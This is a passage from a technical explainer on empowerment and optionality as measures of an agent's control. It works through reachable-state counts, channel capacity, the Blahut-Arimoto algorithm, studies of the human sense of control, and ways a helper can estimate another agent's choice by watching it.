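The five-step figures in the last column come from the published experiments and follow the same pattern as the small case. A fixed box lowers the count nearby, because it occupies one cell and forces a detour to the cells behind it. A pushable box that the agent perceives raises the count nearby, up to 221 if the agent starts on top of the box. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, the count is the same everywhere, as though there were no box.

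Salge and colleagues point out that perceiving a pushable box lets the agent tell more states of the world apart, but doesn't let it bring about any new ones. Perceiving a fixed box makes no difference because the box is in the same position at the end of every sequence of actions.

Adding a detail to the state raises the count only if the agent can change that detail within the horizon and the details already recorded don't determine its final value. Adding the lamp in the locked room doubled the prisoner's count, but adding the weather outside would leave it unchanged. The detail need not matter to anyone, as with the prisoner's ten light switches.

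Modellers can use this rule deliberately. In a 2014 article, Salge and colleagues simulate agents that rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks. Each agent knows the full state of the world, but the researchers count only the places where the agent could end up. The agent therefore has a reason to move blocks only when this gives it access to more places.

If an agent has to compute its own score, the score also depends on what the agent perceives at the start. The 2014 article gives the example of an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid and later reads its coordinates. If it knows where it started, the four moves lead to four predictable readings, so its score is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, it can't predict the reading after any move, and its score is zero. The scores for the maze and the box apply when the agent, or an outside observer, knows the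 starting state exactly.

### How far to look ahead

At a horizon of one step, an agent with five actions can reach at most five states. A longer horizon includes more distant states, which can change which of two places has more reachable states. From the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, an agent can reach five cells in one step and nine in two, but never more than nine. In a long corridor, it can reach three cells in one step, nine in four and eleven in five. The room therefore has more reachable cells at horizons of up to three steps, the two are equal at four, and the corridor has more from five onward. A claim that one situation offers more options than another is incomplete without the horizon.

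A very long horizon removes the differences between cells' scores. The shortest route between two cells of the maze never visits a cell twice, so it takes at most 99 steps. At a horizon of 100, the agent can reach every cell from any starting cell, so all cells score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. In the table, the difference between the best and worst cells is widest at a horizon of two and shrinks at longer horizons.

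Very detailed sensors have a similar effect. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so at a horizon of five the agent scores log₂ 3,125, or 11.6 bits, wherever it is. It would score the same in a locked cell one square wide, where every attempt to move fails, because it would still sense which moves it had tried.

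Both cases arise because the count cannot exceed either the number of action sequences or the number of states. If one of these is far larger than the other, the count may equal the smaller number everywhere, which makes a map of the scores flat. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". They describe agents that know everything and can do everything as seeing no structure in the world, so that they have to act through avatars with limited knowledge and power, much as the gods intervened in the Trojan War through human fighters. A flat map can't guide an agent trying to raise its score or help an observer compare situations. Salge and colleagues leave the right levels of power and detail as an open question.

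If an intervention leaves an agent's optionality unchanged, it may have had no effect on the agent's options, or the score may already have been at its ceiling because the horizon was too long or the state too detailed. Computing the score at several horizons helps distinguish these possibilities, as does comparing it with its two upper limits, which are n times the logarithm of the number of actions and the logarithm of the total number of states.

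Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar world choose its horizon by starting with the lowest possible n and increasing it one step at a time until it can observe some freedom to influence the world. This avoids the ceiling, but an agent that stops at the first differences it finds may miss larger ones further away.

### Local counts and global position

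An n-step count covers only the states within n steps, but it often indicates how well placed an agent is in the whole world. In the maze, Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step score with its average distance to all other cells. Cells with higher scores tended to be closer to the others, although the relationship was rough.

There is an arithmetical reason to expect this. A cell five steps away is out of reach at horizons 0 through 4, so it is missing from five of the counts. Adding up the missing cells at every horizon therefore gives the sum of the distances to all the cells. Average distance combines the counts at all horizons, and an n-step count is one of them. The n-step count will be a good guide to average distance if places with high counts at one horizon also have high counts at the others.

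Anthony and colleagues tested the relationship on two much larger examples. They treated each world state as a point in a network and each action leading from one state to another as a link. Their global measure was *closeness centrality*, the number of other points divided by the sum of the distances to them. It is high for points that are close to the others on average.

Their first network came from the world with the pushable box. They started the agent on top of the box and followed every sequence of 30 actions, which produced 419,121 states. They then compared closeness centrality with the three-, five- and seven-step scores for states in which the box was still at the centre. When the box was within the horizon, both measures rose as the agent got closer to it. When the box was beyond the horizon, the score was constant but closeness centrality still varied. Because the grid is infinite,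 they repeated the calculation with 20 and 25 actions to check whether cutting the network off had distorted the results.

The second was an artificial network of 400,000 points in which a few points have very many links and most have few. Here the two-step score tracked closeness centrality well among the most central points, and the three-step score tracked it better. The relationship weakened at longer horizons because such networks have short routes between almost any two points, so the score approached its maximum. Anthony and colleagues call the correlation strong in both networks, but they show it in scatter plots and don't report a coefficient.

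The count can therefore fail to indicate global position if the horizon is too short or too long. It can also fail because of the world's layout. Suppose a corridor 11 cells long joins two square halls, each 11 cells wide, and meets each hall in the middle of one side. The middle of the corridor is 13.3 steps from the other cells on average, and the centre of a hall is 15.0 steps from them, so the corridor is more central. But at a horizon of five, an agent can reach only 11 cells from the middle of the corridor and 61 from the centre of the hall. The order reverses at longer horizons, and with 20 steps the agent can reach 249 of the 253 cells from the corridor and 148 from the hall. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had worked out in which worlds local scores reflect global properties, but suspect the world has to be fairly uniform.

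Ji and colleagues have since proved a link between empowerment and centrality, but for a different version of each. In their setup, the agent's run ends at a random moment rather than at a fixed horizon, and the agent chooses a "skill", a policy that can respond to what happens along the way, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. They show that empowerment then measures how much faster the agent hits a given future state by committing to one skill than by picking a skill at random on each attempt. The count of reachable states has the same interpretation. An agent that picks one of k destinations at random each time needs k attempts on average to hit a particular one, while an agent that commits to the right sequence needs one. The difference between the logarithms of these two numbers is log₂ k.

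In their simulated grids with a narrow doorway between two areas, where scores were highest depended on how far ahead the agent looked. When runs averaged one step, the doorway scored highest in one grid and the middles of the two areas scored highest in another. When runs averaged 19 steps, the doorway scored highest, which fits the example of the corridor and the halls.

Another grid has a key at the top of a hallway, and the agent needs the key to enter some of the cells. An agent trained to seek high empowerment picked up the key before going to the middle of the room. The most central state in the network of states therefore included having the key as well as being in a particular place.

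Klyubin and colleagues point out, however, that a map of average distances would be little help to an agent avoiding a predator. Empowerment can take the predator into account if the modeller specifies that all the agent's actions have the same result once it has been eaten. A dead agent then scores log₂ 1, or zero, and all the sequences that end in death add only one state to a living agent's count.

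## Measuring control when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose a person can only pull a lever, which sends them to one of eight rooms with equal probability. Their optionality is eight states, or 3 bits, because they could end up in any of the rooms. Their empowerment, the capacity of the channel from their actions to what they later sense, is zero because they can't influence which room they reach. Adding a second lever that works the same way would change neither score. If they can also leave the lever alone and stay in a ninth room, their optionality rises to nine states. Their empowerment rises to 1 bit, because they can now choose whether to leave but not which room they go to.

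The count also doesn't measure partial control. The lamp with the loose wire ends up in the wrong state one time in ten. The person can reach two states, so the count gives 1 bit, but the capacity is only 0.53 bits. If the wire gets worse and the lamp ends up in the wrong state four times in ten, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits and the count is still two.

One possible fix is to count only the states an agent can reach with certainty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines these as the states the agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly t steps. It conjectures that functions of this count and of empowerment each give a lower bound on POWER, the average value of a situation over many possible goals, since an agent can at least go to the best state within its reach. But this count is too strict for most real situations. If an agent chooses between two states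 by sending a signal down a wire, even slight unreliability in the wire reduces the count from two to zero.

| Situation | States the person may reach | States they can be sure of reaching | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever to eight random rooms | 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Lamp with a sound wire | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Lamp that disobeys 10% of the time | 2 | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Lamp that disobeys 40% of the time | 2 | 0 | 0.03 bits |

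The person gets their way 90% of the time, not 53%, even though the faulty switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits. Capacity measures how much information someone could send per flick, with almost no errors, if they used the switch to send a very long message with enough redundancy. A person who wants the lamp on tonight has only one flick, so capacity is an indirect guide to their chances.

Capacity can rise even as the success rate falls. Suppose a panel has eight buttons, one for each of eight rooms. Each button sends the person to its own room half the time and to one of the other seven at random otherwise. The capacity is 0.60 bits, compared with 0.53 for the lamp, because having more results to choose from slightly outweighs the extra noise.

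### The general definition

Salge and colleagues define empowerment for any world, noisy or not, as

E = max I(A; S)

where, as before, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions and S is what it senses afterwards. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions.

Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, write out the mutual information in a form that is easier to compute with. For each action a, let

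d(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(s|a) is the probability of sensing s after action a, and p(s) is the probability of sensing s when the agent picks its action at random from the chosen mix. The *divergence* d(a) measures how much the results of action a differ from those of the whole mix. The mutual information is the average of d(a) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. If all actions have the same outcome probabilities, as with two identical random levers, every d(a) is zero and so is the capacity.

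High empowerment therefore requires both varied results and a reliable link between actions and results. A dimmer dial with eight brightness levels gives 3 bits of empowerment, while an ordinary switch gives 1 bit. If the dial slips, so that turning it left gives one of the four dimmest levels at random and turning it right gives one of the four brightest, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, the same as the switch. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which also compares a dimmer with a switch, reports from two studies that children and adults are sensitive to both variability and controllability.

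The probabilities p(s|a) have to describe what happens when someone *makes* the agent take an action. A record of past behaviour may not show this, which is a problem for anyone estimating another agent's empowerment from recordings. Suppose a man takes his umbrella only on days when rain is coming. An observer who only watched him would find that the umbrella predicts wet pavements very well, and might conclude that he controls the weather. If the observer had him take the umbrella on randomly chosen days, it would no longer predict them. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, and accept passively observed data only when the modeller can rule out common causes and any influence of the result on the action.

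The results of an action usually depend on where the agent is. *State-dependent empowerment* is the capacity when the world is in a particular state r:

E(r) = max I(A; S | r)

The published maps of mazes and grids show this quantity, with one score for each starting cell.

Blurring or corrupting what an agent senses can lower its capacity or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it.

### How to compute the capacity

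Finding the best mix of actions by hand is easy when the actions are symmetrical. With the faulty lamp, nothing distinguishes "on" from "off", so equal probabilities are best. Otherwise researchers use the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with any mix and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results stand out most:

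1. List p(s|a) for every action and every result.
2. Give every action a starting probability, usually the same for all.
3. Work out p(s), the overall probability of each result under the present mix.
4. Work out d(a) for every action.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all of them by their sum so that they add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the mix has almost stopped changing. The capacity is the average of d(a) under the final mix.

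Suppose the person is in the hall, beside a garden door that sticks. If they stay, they are certain to be in the hall a minute later. If they push the door, half the time it opens and they reach the garden, and otherwise they are still in the hall.

With each action at probability ½, they end up in the hall with probability ¾ and in the garden with probability ¼. For staying, the only possible result is the hall, so

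d(stay) = log₂ (1 ÷ ¾) = 0.415

For pushing, the two results are equally likely, so

d(push) = ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 0.208

The average of the two divergences, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the starting mix. Staying has the higher divergence because its result is certain, so the algorithm makes it more likely. The multipliers are 2^0.415 = 1.333 for staying and 2^0.208 = 1.155 for pushing. Multiplying each by its starting probability of ½ gives 0.667 and 0.577, which add up to 1.244. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of 0.536 for staying and 0.464 for pushing.

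| Rounds completed | Probability of pushing | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions have a divergence of 0.322 bits, so step 5 multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the mix doesn't change. Counting reachable states in the same situation gives two states, or 1 bit, which is about three times the capacity.

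Every action must start with a probability above zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. The base of the power in step 5 should also match the base of the logarithm in step 4. Salge and colleagues say they use base-2 logarithms throughout, but their update formula has the exponential function, which matches natural logarithms.

Salge and colleagues suggest stopping the algorithm after a fixed number of rounds or once the estimate changes by less than some threshold. A small change doesn't guarantee that the estimate is near the capacity, since the algorithm may be moving slowly. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a safer rule, which uses the largest factor by which any action's probability grew in the last round. The estimate for the new mix is within log₂ of that factor, in bits, of the capacity. In the example,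 the first round raised the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.536, and log₂ (0.536 ÷ 0.5) is 0.10, so the estimate of 0.317 is at most 0.10 bits too low. The actual error is only 0.004 bits. The estimate never gets worse from one round to the next, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at most in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

Each round is simple, but the table of probabilities can be very large. With noise, a search can no longer merge sequences of actions that reach the same state, because two sequences may lead to the same states with different probabilities. Each sequence needs its own row, so five actions and a horizon of ten give almost ten million rows. Pinto and Ribeiro, who study a communication line that randomly loses parts of a message, handled messages of up to 31 bits by running the algorithm on graphics processors and using the special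 structure of their problem. There are about two billion possible 31-bit messages, the same as the number of action sequences for an agent with two actions and a horizon of 31.

### Knowing the present state

State-dependent empowerment assumes the agent knows what state it is in. Suppose the house has two dark halls that are mirror images. In the east hall, the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garden. In the west hall, the doors are reversed. A person is equally likely to wake up in either hall.

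If they know which hall it is, they score 1 bit. If they have no idea, either door is as likely to lead to the kitchen as to the garden, so they score zero, like the agent on the endless grid that didn't know where it had started. If a faded sign correctly names the hall nine times in ten, each door leads where they expect nine times in ten, so the doors have the same capacity as the faulty lamp switch, 0.53 bits.

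Salge and colleagues call such partial knowledge a *context*, K, and give the ordering

E(no knowledge) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(full knowledge)

where the second and third quantities are averages over the contexts or states the agent might be in. They credit the proof to Philippe Capdepuy. The intuition is that an agent which knows more can always act as though it knew less.

An agent may not need to know everything about its surroundings. If there were ten dark halls, five of each kind, it would take 3.3 bits of information to identify the hall the person was in, but only 1 bit to identify its kind, which is enough for the full score. Salge and colleagues define the best context as the lowest-entropy one that reaches the full score, and suggest that an agent could learn to describe its surroundings by looking for the distinctions that affect what it can do.

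The ordering means that a published score computed from the exact state of the world is an upper limit for an agent that sees less. It also means that telling a person where they are can raise their empowerment without changing their surroundings.

### Reacting along the way

Most calculations over several steps are *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses all its actions at the start. In a *closed-loop* calculation, later actions can depend on what the agent senses along the way.

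Now suppose the halls are lit, but the person is still outside, and a revolving door will put them in one of the two halls at random. In the first minute they go through the revolving door, and in the second they take the left or right door. If they must choose left or right before going in, they have no control over where they end up, so the open-loop capacity is zero. If they can see which hall they are in before choosing, they can reach the kitchen by going left in the east hall and right in the west, or reach the garden by doing the opposite, so the closed-loop capacity is 1 bit.

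The same algorithm can compute both if each plan counts as a single action. The difficulty is the number of plans. With five actions and two steps, there are 25 fixed sequences. If the agent can sense any of four things after the first step, a plan consists of a first action and a second action for each thing it might sense, so there are 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 plans.

A fixed sequence of actions is a plan that ignores what the agent senses, so closed-loop capacity is never lower than open-loop capacity. In a deterministic world with a known starting state the two are equal, because the agent can predict everything it will sense. Salge and colleagues expected little difference in most other settings, though they presented this as a hypothesis and cited an example by Capdepuy in which feedback raised empowerment. The revolving door is an extreme case, but people constantly correct their course, and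 an open-loop score may seriously understate what they can do in an unpredictable environment.

### Three stars and a Rubik's cube

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, the sprint submission that introduced the word "optionality", argues that the count of reachable states includes some that nobody could reach on purpose. It gives two examples. In the first, an agent has a little energy to push around three stars that orbit each other. The system is *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences grow into large ones. The agent's nudges could therefore lead to a vast number of distant futures, but the agent can't tell which nudge leads to which. In the second, a person holding a scrambled Rubik's cube could in principle turn it into any of its arrangements, but doesn't know how. The submission concludes that someone could inflate the count by making the world more chaotic,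 and that a good measure should test whether an agent can reach a particular state when it tries to.

Switching from the count to capacity seems to answer the complaint about the stars, but whether it does depends on what the modeller puts into the channel. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, worked out how capacity depends on sensitivity when an agent can push only weakly. Each independent direction in which the agent can push contributes

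½ log (1 + ρσ)

where σ is the effort the agent puts into that direction and ρ measures how strongly the later state responds. More sensitive dynamics mean a larger ρ, so chaos *raises* this capacity. But random disturbances to the motion pass through the same dynamics as the agent's pushes, so chaos amplifies them too.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent's push and its sensor's error each have a variance of 1, and the dynamics multiply the push by some factor before the sensor reads the result. In the last column, random disturbances with a variance of ⅓ enter along with the push.

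| Factor by which the dynamics multiply a push | Capacity if only the sensor is noisy | Capacity if disturbances enter with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 3.33 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 1.00 bit |

If the only noise is in the sensor, each further doubling of the factor adds about one bit of capacity, without limit. Disturbances cap the capacity at 1 bit, however chaotic the system is, because the noise grows along with the agent's signal.

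Not knowing the stars' exact starting positions has a similar effect. An agent that knows them only roughly is like the person in the dark hall. Averaged over all the places the stars might be, every nudge has much the same spread of distant results, so the capacity is close to zero. But if a modeller simulates the stars exactly, with no disturbances and a known starting point, each nudge leads to its own predictable future. Capacity then equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and chaos inflates both. A high empowerment score in a chaotic simulation is therefore suspect unless the calculation includes realistic limits on what the agent knows.

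Sensitivity sometimes gives an agent real control. Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that starts by hanging down, with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller's only instruction was to move towards states with higher empowerment, looking half a second ahead. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it stood upright, then held it there with very small forces. The upright position has high empowerment because it is so sensitive that a slight push determines which way the pendulum falls. The method also balanced a double pendulum, which can move chaotically, using a motor only at the joint between the two halves. The controller could make use of sensitivity because it could predict the effects of its pushes over half a second.

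Capacity, like a count of reachable states, gives a champion and a beginner the same score on a Rubik's cube. Nothing random happens to the cube, and its owner can see every sticker, so there is no noise to lower the score. Any arrangement can be reached within 20 turns of a face, fewer than the 94 moves given in the submission. There are about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so at a horizon of 20 turns everyone who can turn the cube has an empowerment of 65.2 bits. Skill makes no difference because the "max" in the definition assumes that the agent can find the best way of choosing actions without effort.

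A shorter horizon makes the score a little more realistic. In one turn, anyone can produce any of 18 arrangements, or 4.2 bits, and a beginner can see what each turn will do. The score becomes unrealistic only when the horizon is too long for the beginner to picture the result.

Another approach replaces the true probabilities with the ones the person believes. A beginner who has no idea what a given series of twenty turns will do would predict the same jumble for nearly all of them, so their score would be close to zero. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate, which depends on how good its model of the world is. But a bad model can also make the estimate too high. Someone who believes that the way they pull the random lever determines the result could credit themselves with 3 bits of control. For people, a more direct remedy is to model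 how well they can plan, as some measures of human power do.

### Which kind of reachability people prefer

Control could plausibly be measured by counting possible outcomes, counting certain outcomes, or using something in between. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, asked which of these measures matches people's own sense of control. They define that sense as how ready someone is to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. In their formal version, the agent chooses a state to wait in, a randomly chosen goal state is revealed, and the agent has one step to reach it.

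Where an agent should wait depends on what it wants to maximise. If it wants the highest expected reward, it should wait where it has the most distinct actions. If it wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward, it should wait where it can be sure of reaching the most states. If it wants the best chance that the reward is possible, it should wait where it has some chance of reaching the most states. Modirshanechi and colleagues report proofs of all three results, and find that each earlier measure of control they examined captures only one of these ideas.

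For example, suppose a coin will appear in one of eight places. One room has three buttons, each of which always puts the coin in one particular place. Another room has two buttons. The first puts the coin in one of four places at random, and the second puts it in one of the other four at random.

| | Three reliable buttons | Two unreliable buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct actions | 3 | 2 |
| Places the person can be sure of reaching | 3 | 0 |
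| Places the person may reach | 3 | 8 |
| Average chance of getting the coin | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the coin is theirs for certain | 3/8 | 0 |
| Chance that the coin is at least possible to get | 3/8 | 1 |

In this example, capacity agrees with the number of actions. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the reliable room and 1 bit in the unreliable room, where the person controls only which group of four they land in.

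To cover all three ideas, Modirshanechi and colleagues propose a measure called *degree-ℓ empowerment*. It uses the "reachability" of each state, which is the probability of getting there with the best available action. The parameter ℓ adjusts how much uncertain prospects count. Values above 1 favour certainty, values below 1 favour possibility, and a value of exactly 1 gives the number of distinct actions. One such function raises each reachability to the power ℓ and adds up the results. The reliable room then scores 3 whatever ℓ is, while the unreliable room scores 8 × (¼)^ℓ, which is 0.5 when ℓ is 2, 2 when ℓ is 1, and 4 when ℓ is ½. A person with an ℓ of ½ would therefore choose the unreliable room.

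The experiment used a game of this kind with 12 virtual rooms. Each room was a three-by-three grid, and a gold coin would appear in one of the cells around the edge. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how unpredictable each action was. On each of 132 trials, participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in, knowing that the experimenter would then pick the best available action for them. Having the experimenter pick the action removes the problem of the Rubik's cube, because participants didn't have to consider whether they would find the right action themselves.

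Degree-ℓ empowerment best fit the choices of 50 of the 71 participants and predicted more than 80% of their decisions. A simple count of actions fit best for 17, and a model that gave each room its own arbitrary value fit best for the other four. Of the 50, about two-thirds favoured possible reachability and one-third favoured certain reachability. None had an ℓ of 1, although tests showed that the method could have detected this.

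Most of the 50 therefore leaned towards the bare count of possible states, which the random lever shows to be a poor guide to control. The count remains a poor guide, because the experiment shows which rooms people prefer, not how well those rooms serve them. In the example above, someone who chooses the unreliable room gets the coin a quarter of the time instead of three-eighths. But the experiment does suggest that a helper that maximised capacity, or any other single measure, would disappoint some people, because those who like certainty and those who like possibility can disagree about which room gives them more control.

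The participants also filled in questionnaires about how much they feel in charge of their lives and how well they tolerate uncertainty. One pattern in the answers correlated with ℓ at 0.45. People who said their own actions determine what happens to them tended to have a lower ℓ, which means they put more weight on possibility. Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to examine this link. The game covered only a single step and only gains. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a preprint that builds its measure from the same three factors, extends the test to losses. In its two experiments, participants prepared either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments, and the measure predicted their preferences in both.

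## Measuring another agent's options by watching it

To calculate the scores in the previous sections, a modeller needs a list of the agent's actions and a way to work out where each one leads. A helper that meets an unfamiliar agent often has neither. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) supplied both. In its grid world, the helper simulated 1,000 possible futures in which the person could step into any free neighbouring cell, then took the logarithm of the number of different final states. The helper needed a simulator and an assumption about how people move, but it didn't need to know the person's goal or habits.

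The helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues designed has neither, and learns only by watching the world change from one state to the next. It can't learn about actions the leader never takes, so all three of Franzmeyer's measures describe the leader's future under the leader's own policy.

### The three formulas

Let P(s) be the probability that the leader's policy takes the world from its present state to state s in n steps, and let π(a) be the probability that the leader's next action is a. Then:

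- Discrete choice = the number of states s with P(s) > 0
- Entropic choice = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s)
- Immediate choice = −Σₐ π(a) log₂ π(a)

Suppose the leader is standing in front of four doors and goes through them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its discrete choice is 4, or 2 bits. Its entropic choice is

0.7 × log₂ (1 ÷ 0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

Discrete choice is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it counts a door the leader uses once a year the same as one it uses daily. It is also impractical in large worlds, because one observation of a rare state changes the count as much as a thousand observations of a common one. Entropic choice accounts for how likely each state is, and a helper can estimate it from a sample of outcomes.

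Immediate choice simplifies entropic choice by looking only one step ahead. The two are equal at that horizon if each action has one certain result and no two actions share a result. In the example, each door leads somewhere different, so immediate choice is also 1.36 bits. If the leader is shut in a one-square cell and is equally likely to try moving north, south, east or west or to stay put, its immediate choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but its entropic choice is zero because it always ends up in the same place.

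*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant using a measure similar to immediate choice. The leader is a programmer, and the next action is the next fragment of text they type. The entropy of that action is an upper limit on how much information it can carry about the later text. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from the probability p that a language model assigns to what the programmer actually wrote. The surprise of that text is log₂ (1 ÷ p), and the average surprise is the estimate. In the example with the doors, the usual door has a surprise of 0.51 bits and each of the others 3.32 bits, and the weighted average is again 1.36. The assistant learns to write the unsurprising text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. This method needs only a collection of existing text, but if the language model predicts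 the programmer badly, the average surprise will be higher than the true entropy.

### Building the estimate from observations

In small worlds, Franzmeyer's helper estimates a *transition matrix*, T, a table with one row and one column for each state. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that state j follows state i. The helper works as follows:

1. Record each change of state.
2. For each state, work out how often each other state came next, as a fraction of all the times the leader was there. These fractions form one row of T.
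3. Start with a probability of 1 for the present state and 0 for all others, and multiply by T once for each step of the horizon.
4. Count the states whose probability is above zero to get discrete choice, or compute the entropy of the probabilities to get entropic choice.

Suppose a helper watches the homebody with the key. In 100 minutes that began in the room, the person stayed there 90 times and went to the hall 10 times. In 40 minutes that began in the hall, they ended up in each of the four places 10 times. This gives two rows of T:

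| From | To room | To hall | To kitchen | To garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After one minute, a person who starts in the room is there with probability 0.9 and in the hall with probability 0.1. After two minutes, the probability of being in the room is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835, and the same method gives 0.115 for the hall and 0.025 each for the kitchen and garden. The helper therefore calculates a discrete choice of 4 and an entropic choice of 0.84 bits, which match the earlier figures even though it does not know that the person has a key.

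With fewer observations, the helper could easily have underestimated the person's options. If it had watched for only 20 minutes, starting with the person in the room, there would have been a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the person never left. The helper would then have estimated a discrete choice of 1 and an entropic choice of zero, the same as for a prisoner without a key. If the helper has never seen the leader in a particular state, it has no fractions to use for that state, and the modeller has to choose a default.

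Entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) explains. A standard fix, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (m − 1)/2N to an estimate in natural-logarithm units, where m is the number of different outcomes seen and N is the number of observations. If a helper saw the leader use the four doors 7, 1, 1 and 1 times, the correction would raise its estimate from 1.36 to 1.57 bits. But it adds nothing when the helper has seen only one outcome, so it wouldn't improve the estimate for an agent that never left home. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) identifies unseen outcomes as the main source of the error. In one of its simulated samples, only 141 of 1,000 possible outcomes appeared. A helper counting those would report 7.1 bits of discrete choice instead of 10.0. Helpers will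 therefore tend to underestimate the leader's options in places the leader rarely visits.

Multiplying by T repeatedly also assumes that the leader's next move depends only on the present state. Suppose the leader spends the day carrying things back and forth between the kitchen and the garden through the hall. Two minutes after leaving the kitchen, the leader is always in the garden. But the helper has seen the leader go from the hall to the kitchen as often as to the garden, so it gives each a probability of ½ and reports 1 bit of entropic choice instead of zero.

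A hidden goal has a similar effect. In the model of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person's policy depends on a goal that the robot can't see, and sometimes on what has already happened. If someone heads straight for the kitchen on half of all days and straight for the garden on the other half, the pooled record shows 1 bit of choice at the hall, even though the goal already determines where they go on any given day.

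For worlds too large for a matrix, Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helper train a neural network to predict the leader's actions and compute immediate choice from its predictions. In their two more complex games, they instead computed immediate choice directly from the leader's own policy, so that errors in the estimate would not affect the results. Those experiments therefore test whether maximising immediate choice is useful, but not whether a helper could estimate it by watching.

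### Leaving out the helper's own movements

The helper is part of the world it observes. Suppose the leader is locked in the room while the helper tosses a coin to decide whether to stand in the kitchen or the garden. If the state records where both of them are, its entropy is 1 bit, even though the leader can't go anywhere. A helper trying to maximise this entropy could do so just by wandering about.

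Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore *condition* entropic choice on the helper's actions, which means computing the uncertainty that remains once those actions are known:

H(S | helper's actions) = H(S, helper's actions) − H(helper's actions)

In the example, both terms on the right are 1 bit, so the leader's entropic choice is zero. The helper still gets credit for changing what the leader can do. If the helper unlocks the door and the leader is then equally likely to stay or leave, the conditioned entropy is 1 bit. Immediate choice needs no adjustment if both agents act at the same time, because the leader chooses without seeing the helper's action.

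To make the calculation manageable, they also assume that the helper's state stays the same for all n steps. The helper keeps a separate transition matrix for each state it could be in, and each matrix gives the probabilities for steps during which the helper stays in that state. This requires far more observations, because every row now describes a combination of the two agents' positions.

The assumption also hides options that depend on the helper moving. Suppose the leader has to pass through two gates in a row, each open only while the helper stands on its switch. A helper that stands still can keep only one gate open, so when the leader is in front of the first gate, the estimate leaves out all places beyond the second. Conditioning also removes only the helper's movements, so if a cat wanders around the house and the state records where it is, the cat adds to the leader's entropic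 choice.

### The exact relation to empowerment

Suppose the world is deterministic once the helper's actions are fixed, the leader can sense the resulting state, and its policy gives every available action some probability. Then

entropic choice ≤ log₂ (discrete choice) = empowerment

The inequality holds because entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and the equality holds because every sequence of actions has some chance of occurring. In the four-door example, the three quantities are 1.36, 2 and 2 bits.

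Franzmeyer and colleagues appear to make a stronger claim, that in a deterministic world "empowerment becomes equal to entropic choice". The mutual information between the leader's actions and the later state is H(S) − H(S | A). In a deterministic world H(S | A) is zero, which leaves H(S), the entropic choice. But they take the action probabilities from the leader's policy, while the definition used by Salge and colleagues leaves the agent "free to act", whatever its usual behaviour. Their equation therefore gives effective empowerment, which is 1.36 bits for the leader with the four doors, while its empowerment is 2 bits.

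Ji and colleagues trace this distinction to Philippe Capdepuy, who called the lower quantity "actualized empowerment". Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls that quantity "on-policy empowerment" and uses it as a lower limit on empowerment proper.

That lower limit can fail if the world is random and the leader reacts to events along the way. Suppose a revolving door puts the leader in the east or west hall with equal probability, and the leader then salutes if in the east hall and bows if in the west. The action reveals the hall, so the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the final state is 1 bit. But the leader's empowerment is zero, because no action could change which hall they ended up in. An observer can avoid this mistake by looking at one action at a time, given the state in which the leader took it, provided that state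 includes everything that influenced the decision.

### Leaders with fixed habits

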